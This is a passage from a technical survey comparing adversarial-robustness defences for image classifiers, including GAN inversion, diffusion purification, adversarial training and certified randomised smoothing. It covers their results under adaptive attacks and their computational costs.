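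*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents a counterexample. Parametric Noise Injection adds random noise of a learned strength inside the classifier, and the paper that introduced it had reported none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues combined it with adversarial training on 100 ImageNet classes. At an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack rose from 50.9% without the noise to 60.6% with it. When the attack averaged each gradient over 25 runs, accuracy with the noise was 44.5%, so the noise had made the classifier less robust. The same happened in all sixteen versions they tested, across two architectures and two budgets.

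Popovic and colleagues recommend adding gradient averaging to the checklist, but warn that even this may miss some cases. A defence that shows any of the signs should be tested with a better attack, and the other tests are still necessary even if it shows none.

### Which defences have faced which tests

The table lists the lowest accuracy found for each kind of test. Budgets differ, so the figures do not rank the defences.

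| Defence | Attack on the classifier alone | BPDA | Latent-space attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense-GAN | MNIST 83%, Fashion-MNIST 34% | MNIST 55%, Fashion-MNIST 27% | MNIST 3% |
| InvGAN | MNIST 78%, Fashion-MNIST 28%, CIFAR-10 58%, CelebA 90% | MNIST 87%, Fashion-MNIST 71% | Encoder-based approximation only: 92%, 49%, 61%, 90% |
| Conditional GAN inversion | Has no separate classifier | None; PGD on its own losses: MNIST 86%, Fashion-MNIST 37% | None |
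| GAN with attack dictionary | MNIST 84%, Fashion-MNIST 66%, CIFAR-10 78% (averages over three norms) | None | None |
| Robust Manifold Defense | MNIST 96%, without inversion | None | No accuracy for the full defence |

Defense-GAN has undergone all three tests. The 3% figure applies to an ℓ2 budget of 4.0, so it doesn't show how robust the defence is at smaller budgets. The 27% figure under BPDA on Fashion-MNIST comes from a comparison by Alirezaei and Tasdizen.

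InvGAN was tested against an encoder-based attack that was probably weak. Its images lowered the undefended classifier's accuracy only to 84% on CIFAR-10 and 96% on CelebA, whereas FGSM lowered it to 16% and 5%. This comparison is only suggestive because the attack targeted a different system, but the 90% on CelebA is still poor evidence of robustness.

Conditional GAN inversion was tested with an attack on its actual decision rule, which is better evidence than an attack on a separate classifier. Alirezaei and Tasdizen considered BPDA unnecessary because the method's gradients are usable. That is a reasonable argument for skipping BPDA, but not for skipping a search of the generator's range for the wrong classes.

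Thaker and colleagues' method, which uses a GAN with an attack dictionary, scored 78% on CIFAR-10. This result supports claims only about attackers who do not know about the defence.

**The Robust Manifold Defense**'s 96% is for the retrained classifier alone, so it does not show what inversion would add.

### What a full test costs

For example, each run of Defense-GAN on MNIST with 200 steps and ten restarts needs 2,000 generator evaluations and one classifier evaluation, counting a forward pass and any backward pass as one evaluation. The table gives the compute needed for one reasonable set of tests on a single image.

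| Test | Settings | Generator evaluations | Classifier evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 10 runs | 20,000 | 10 |
| BPDA | 100 steps × 20 runs per gradient × 5 restarts | 20,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Latent-space search | One inversion, then 50,000 steps with 100 noise vectors each | 52,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Gradient-free attack | 10,000 queries | 20,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Final measurement | 3 perturbations × 10 new runs | 60,000 | 30 |
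| **Total** | | **40,132,000** | **5,020,040** |

Each run of the defence takes 0.44 seconds, so the roughly 20,000 runs per image take about 2.5 hours. A test on 100 images would take ten days on one graphics card, and one on 1,000 would take over three months. Doubling the BPDA steps to check for convergence would add more than an hour per image.

If this takes too much compute, testing fewer images is better than weakening the attack. With 100 images, the margin of error is at most about 10 percentage points, compared with 3 points for 1,000 images. A weaker attack makes the defence look better than it is, by an unknown amount.

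The tester should run the latent-space search first. It accounts for only 0.13% of the generator evaluations and was the most effective attack against Defense-GAN. If it reduces accuracy below the claimed level, the tester can reject the claim without running the attacks that need more computation.

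## Choosing between GAN inversion and other defences

For most image classifiers in late 2026, another defence is better than GAN inversion, though inversion still has a few specialised uses. If the defender can retrain the classifier, adversarial training is the defence whose robustness has been best tested. If they need a proof of robustness, randomised smoothing with a denoiser gives one, but only for small perturbations. If neither suits, purification with a diffusion model handles more kinds of image than inversion does, although attackers who know about it have defeated it too.

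### How diffusion purification works

Diffusion models generate images by gradually removing Gaussian noise. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, turned this into a defence called DiffPure, which has two steps:

1. Add noise to the input, giving √a · x' + √(1 − a) · n, where n is standard Gaussian noise and a, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the image remains.
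2. Run the diffusion model's denoising steps from that point and give the result to the classifier.

The noise should mask the perturbation but leave the object recognisable. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure runs the noising process for a tenth of its full length. With the standard noise schedule and pixel values from 0 to 1, the noise has an ℓ2 norm of about 9.4, whereas a perturbation within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 has an ℓ2 norm of at most about 1.7. The denoiser then fills in the hidden details from what it learned about clean images.

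Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise brings the distribution of attacked images closer to that of clean ones. They also bound the distance between the purified image and the clean one by the length of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with the amount of noise. This bound is smallest when the defence adds no noise and returns the attacked image unchanged, so it doesn't prove that purification removes any of the perturbation.

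### Why diffusion models replaced GANs

A diffusion purifier doesn't search for a latent code, so it needs no restarts and can't fail to find one. It also starts from the input itself, which preserves the image's layout. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 89% with DiffPure, while *Invert and Defend* measured 44% for Defense-GAN and 66% for InvGAN. DiffPure's clean accuracy was 68% on ImageNet, for which none of the inversion defences described earlier has a result. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MANI-Pure*, attribute the decline of GAN purifiers to limited image quality and vulnerability to adaptive attacks.

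Nie and colleagues also compared DiffPure with StyleGAN2 inversion on high-quality photographs of faces, using two classifiers, one for whether a person wore glasses and one for whether they were smiling. They attacked with BPDA, averaging gradients over the defence's randomness, under an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255.

| Purifier | Glasses, clean | Glasses, attacked | Smiling, clean | Smiling, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
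| StyleGAN2, search | 97.8% | 10.8% | 93.5% | 3.4% |
| StyleGAN2, encoder then search | 99.4% | 26.4% | 93.7% | 0.8% |
| StyleGAN2, encoder alone | 94.0% | 75.0% | 90.6% | 40.4% |
| DiffPure | 93.8% | 90.6% | 87.6% | 59.1% |

The two methods that search the latent space performed best on clean images and worst under attack. They ran for 500 steps in W+, the extended latent space that can reproduce cats and damaged photographs as well as faces, so they probably reproduced much of the perturbation too. The encoder alone copies the input less exactly and was far more robust.

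However, the comparison favours DiffPure, whose true accuracy on these faces is probably lower than the table suggests. BPDA usually treats the purifier as the identity function, which is a good approximation for an inversion search that copies its input closely. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that diffusion purifiers make structured changes even to clean images, so BPDA works poorly against them.

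### How DiffPure's robustness fell under stronger tests

Nie and colleagues reported 70.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, about five percentage points above the best adversarially trained classifier of the same architecture. Their attack needed a gradient through about 100 denoising steps. Storing every step takes too much memory, so they used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation numerically. Numerical errors make this gradient less accurate.

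Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced the denoising process with one that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps, and differentiated through it directly. They ran 200 steps of PGD and averaged each gradient over 20 runs. DiffPure's accuracy under this attack was 46.8%, compared with 74.4% when PGD used the adjoint method. Accuracy was 63.6% under AutoAttack with gradients from the shortened process, so AutoAttack was the weaker attack here. *ADBM* later computed the full gradient and got 45.8%, which suggests that the shortened process was a good substitute.

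Lee and Kim also report a result directly relevant to inversion. The diffusion purifier GDMP can add guidance, which pulls the purified image towards the input as it forms. The table shows GDMP's CIFAR-10 accuracy at the same budget.

| Guidance | Clean | BPDA | PGD with direct gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7% | 75.2% | 38.4% |
| Squared pixel error | 90.0% | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| Structural similarity | 93.8% | 74.0% | 6.9% |

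Keeping the defence's output close to its input improved clean accuracy but made the defence much easier to attack, and testing with BPDA revealed almost none of this added vulnerability. GAN inversion probably has the same trade-off, since its only objective is closeness to the input.

In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found further errors in the code behind earlier attacks. For example, rounding could make the gradient computation use slightly different time steps from the purification. They corrected these errors and counted an attack as successful if any of several purifications led to a wrong label. Robust accuracy then dropped below 17.2%.

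That way of counting represents an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) had already argued in *DiffHammer* that testing a single purification underestimates this risk. But the count includes random mistakes unrelated to the attack, so the 17.2% is not comparable with Lee and Kim's 46.8%. Classifying several purified copies and taking a majority vote restored part of the robustness.

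Kassis and colleagues then defeated the majority vote as well, reducing accuracy to about 0% with perturbations that change neighbouring pixels together. These smooth changes resemble natural image content. The attack limits them by a measure of perceptual similarity instead of an ℓ∞ budget, so the result doesn't show that accuracy is zero at 8/255. *TARO* (2026) also measured 0.0% accuracy for a version of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 under this attack, but reports much better results for its own purifier, which optimises the image at test time. Defences of that type have a poor record when other researchers re-test them.

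Kassis and colleagues attribute these failures to the denoiser itself being a neural network. An attacker who follows the gradient of the whole system finds inputs that the denoiser turns into images of the wrong class. Their theorem describes this as changing the denoiser's parameters, but the parameters stay fixed and the attacker controls only the input.

### Attacks that transfer between purifiers

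Keeping the choice of purifier secret gives little protection. Wang, Zheng and colleagues computed perturbations on one diffusion purifier with only three denoising steps, then tried them on eight other purifiers. The attack used an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and 40 PGD steps, with five runs per gradient. All the purifiers fed the same ResNet-50 classifier, and the test used 500 ImageNet-style images that every system labelled correctly before the attack.

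| Target | Attack on the classifier alone | Attack through the three-step purifier |
|---|---|---|
| Average filter | 31.4% | 94.2% |
| Gaussian noise and blur | 32.8% | 96.2% |
| JPEG compression | 19.4% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 6.0% | 63.6% |
| MimicDiffusion | 24.8% | 80.8% |
| ContrastDiff | 5.0% | 58.0% |
| DCDefense | 6.0% | 69.6% |
| SSNI | 6.2% | 91.2% |

These are attack success rates, so higher figures mean weaker defences. The paper's average of 80.4% includes the undefended classifier. Without it, the average is 79.5%. The average for the five diffusion purifiers alone is 72.6%.

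DiffPure kept the right label on 36.4% of the images. Lee and Kim measured 38.7% accuracy on ImageNet at the same perturbation budget, with an attack that used DiffPure's gradients. The two tests used different images, but the first attacker seems to have lost little by not knowing the purifier.

The attacker knew the exact classifier, which makes transfer easier. They also had to compute the perturbations through a suitable purifier, since those computed through the average filter fooled DiffPure only 7.4% of the time. Wang and colleagues list Defense-GAN among related defences but did not test it, so it is unknown whether perturbations from this attack would survive GAN inversion.

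### Which weaknesses inversion shares

Diffusion purification has had many of the same problems as Defense-GAN. Both defences run a long procedure that is hard to differentiate, which made them look more robust in early tests than they were. Both can also produce images that the classifier mislabels.

Randomness also made both defences look stronger than they were. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested attackers who know the random numbers in advance, and concluded that diffusion purifiers evade attacks through randomness and have little ability to remove perturbations. An experiment by Nie and colleagues supports this. When they made the denoising steps deterministic, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 70.6% to 39.9%, although the initial noise was still random. Random errors in the search partly protected Defense-GAN too, until attackers averaged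 over them.

Only inversion has problems with the representation gap, failed searches, and on-range adversarial examples, which an attacker finds by searching the latent code. Attackers cannot use this shortcut against DiffPure, because it alters every input and the perturbation must still work after DiffPure adds fresh noise. Attacking DiffPure therefore takes more computation, though not a prohibitive amount. Wang and colleagues needed 2.3 minutes per image.

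### Adversarial training

Lee and Kim compared adversarial training with DiffPure and with their own purifier, which runs eight cycles of noising and denoising. Each cell gives accuracy under ℓ∞ attack, then clean accuracy in brackets.

| Dataset and budget | Best adversarial training | DiffPure | Lee and Kim's purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 66.0% (87.5%) | 46.8% (90.1%) | 55.8% (90.2%) |
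| SVHN (house numbers), 8/255 | 60.9% (94.2%) | 34.3% (97.9%) | 49.7% (95.6%) |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 39.1% (63.9%) | 38.7% (71.5%) | 42.2% (70.7%) |

Purification performed better only on ImageNet, where Lee and Kim attacked the purifiers with 20 PGD steps instead of 200, so its advantage there may be due to the weaker attack.

Adversarial training has since improved. In 2025, Huang, Wu and colleagues tested two leading classifiers from RobustBench, DIAT and MeanSparse, on 512 CIFAR-10 images. Both labelled about 93% of the clean images correctly. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, accuracy fell to 70.5% for DIAT and 68.9% for MeanSparse. On ImageNet, Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested four adversarially trained classifiers with ten-step PGD at 4/255. The attack fooled a ConvNeXt-B on 14.2% of images and the other three on 32% to 42%. This test excluded images that any of the classifiers had mislabelled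 before the attack, so accuracy over all images would be lower.

Recent purification papers report much higher figures. Huang and colleagues' MANI-Pure, which adds more noise at the frequencies where perturbations concentrate, reportedly has 92.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 68.9% on ImageNet under AutoAttack at the same budgets. But they ran PGD for only ten steps with ten runs per gradient, and on CIFAR-10 it lowered DiffPure's accuracy only from 86.5% to 85.6%. Lee and Kim's longer attack had cut it to 46.8%. The classifiers differed, which may explain part of the gap, but an attack that barely affects DiffPure can't show that a newer purifier is robust.

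The main drawback of adversarial training is that it protects best against the attacks used in training. Nie and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on ℓ∞ attacks. Its accuracy was 49.0% under ℓ∞ attacks, 19.2% under ℓ2 attacks of length 1, and 4.8% under an attack that shifts pixels. DiffPure's accuracy was 55% to 71% under all three, but those attacks used adjoint gradients, which Lee and Kim later found too weak.

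Adding a purifier to a robust classifier can make it less accurate under attack. Lee and Kim found this using stronger attacks than Nie and colleagues, who had reported that the combination helped. One adversarially trained classifier's accuracy under attack fell from 69.0% to 58.2% when a diffusion purifier was added. Generative models seem more useful during training, since Nie and colleagues note that extra images from diffusion models improve adversarial training.

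### Certified robustness from random noise

All the accuracies so far are upper bounds. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model to get a lower bound. They extend randomised smoothing with a single pass through the diffusion model, which removes the noise from each noisy copy of the image before the classifier labels it.

Suppose that the noise has standard deviation σ and that at least a share p of all possible noisy copies would receive the most common label. Then no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

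σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the majority, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard Gaussian's cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 97.7%, for example, this radius is 0.5.

The guarantee holds because a perturbation moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the share of copies with each label can change only by a limited amount. The proof makes no assumptions about the denoiser or the classifier, so a poor denoiser lowers p and shrinks the radius but doesn't invalidate the guarantee. The guarantee also holds if the attacker knows everything about the defence.

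Carlini and colleagues used existing diffusion models and classifiers without retraining them. On ImageNet, 71.1% of images received a correct label with a certified radius of at least 0.5, falling to 54.3% at a radius of 1 and 13.1% at 3. On CIFAR-10, the figure was 76.7% at 0.25 and 32.1% at 1, and fine-tuning the classifier added two to three points. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) improved on these results by correcting for a mismatch between denoised images and those the classifier was trained on.

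These radii are small. An ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 on a 224 × 224 colour image allows a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of up to 6.1. A perturbation at a radius of 0.5, spread evenly over the image, changes each colour value by only about a third of one level on the 0–255 scale. Kassis and colleagues object that many imperceptible perturbations exceed the certified radius, and the certificate does not cover those. Within the radius, however, it is the only protection in this comparison that no future attack can break.

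A certificate and a convergence guarantee are both proofs, but they concern different parts of a defence.

| | Convergence guarantee | Robustness certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The search for a latent code | The label |
| Conclusion | The search approaches its target, such as the closest image in the range | The label stays the same for every perturbation within the radius |
| Conditions | Properties of the generator's weights or the search path | Enough noisy copies receive the same label |
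| If the attacker submits an on-range adversarial example | The search may converge to the attacker's image | The label can't change if the perturbation is within the radius |

Neither guarantees that the label is right, so the certified accuracies above count only images with a correct label. The certificate also has a small chance of being wrong, because the defender must estimate p from a sample. But the defender can check the certificate's condition for each image, whereas the local error bound depends on a true code that is unknown for a real photograph.

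GAN inversion could serve as the denoiser in this method. Inversion removes random noise well, and the certificate would be valid whether or not the search converges. The obstacle is computation time, since inverting 10,000 noisy copies would take over an hour at the 0.44 seconds per image measured for Defense-GAN on small images.

### Comparing the costs

The times below come from different graphics cards and image sizes, so only large differences mean much.

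| Defence | Input | Work per image | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained classifier | ImageNet photograph | One classifier pass | About 0.06 s |
| Defense-GAN | 28 × 28 pixels, grey | 2,000 gradient steps | 0.44 s |
| DiffPure | CIFAR-10 photograph | 100 denoising steps | 10.6 s |
| DiffPure | ImageNet photograph | 150 denoising steps | 17.1 s |
| Smoothing, with certificate | CIFAR-10 photograph | 100,000 noisy copies | About 2 minutes |

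The first row uses the time Nie and colleagues measured for an undefended ResNet-50, since adversarial training changes the weights but not the architecture. The extra computation happens during training, when the developer has to compute attacks on the training images. A smoothed classifier needs far fewer copies if it only has to return a label, and Carlini and colleagues give ten as an example. On ImageNet, they report 1.5 seconds for one round of denoising and classification. If that applies to each copy, a certificate from 10,000 copies would take about four hours.

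Inversion is therefore not especially slow for small images. Diffusion purification was slower, and *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) calls its many denoising steps a critical bottleneck. Newer versions take fewer steps. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) placed diffusion purifiers in front of an AI agent that chooses products on a web page. Reducing one purifier from 200 steps to four cut the time per run from 45.6 to 1.05 seconds and barely changed its robustness.

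In that study, the attacker could alter one product photo by up to 64/255 per colour value. The four-step purifier kept 87.5% accuracy when the attacker didn't know about it and 57.5% when they did. With JPEG compression, accuracy fell from 40.0% to 8.3%. The results for informed attackers have a wide margin of error because they come from only 60 pages, and 57.5% is an upper bound because the attack averaged each gradient over only two runs.

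Lin and colleagues also found that shrinking photographs to the diffusion model's usual 256 × 256 pixels lowered the agent's accuracy on questions about text in the picture by 35.7 points. Purifying overlapping tiles at full resolution lowered it by only 4.0 points. A GAN generator usually has a fixed output size too, but one trained on whole faces could not process a web page tile by tile.

### Where inversion still has a use

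Inversion leaves the classifier unchanged, which helps a defender who can't retrain it. Diffusion purification and denoised smoothing have the same advantage, and publicly available diffusion models cover many kinds of image, so being unable to retrain the classifier is not enough reason to choose a GAN.

A more distinctive benefit of GAN inversion is the residual, the difference between the input image and its reconstruction. It can be used to detect perturbations computed without the generator, but not those that keep the image within the generator's range. DiffPure also changes the image by a measurable amount, but part of that change comes from the noise it adds.

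Inversion with an attack dictionary can also estimate the type of attack, though less reliably on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. An investigator could use this to sort suspicious images by attack type, if the attackers had not designed them to mislead the method.

Both uses need a generator that reproduces clean images well, which is most realistic in a narrow domain such as aligned photographs of faces. Even on faces, DiffPure was more robust than StyleGAN2 inversion in Nie and colleagues' tests. A face encoder without a search is a reasonable option when speed matters, since it needs only one pass through the encoder and one through the generator. However, its accuracies of 75% and 40% under attack are upper bounds, because an attacker could differentiate through both networks directly.

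The safest arrangement is to have an adversarially trained classifier label the original image while inversion runs separately and flags inputs with large reconstruction residuals for review. Poor reconstructions then can't reduce the classifier's accuracy, and an attacker who keeps the residual small still has to fool the classifier.
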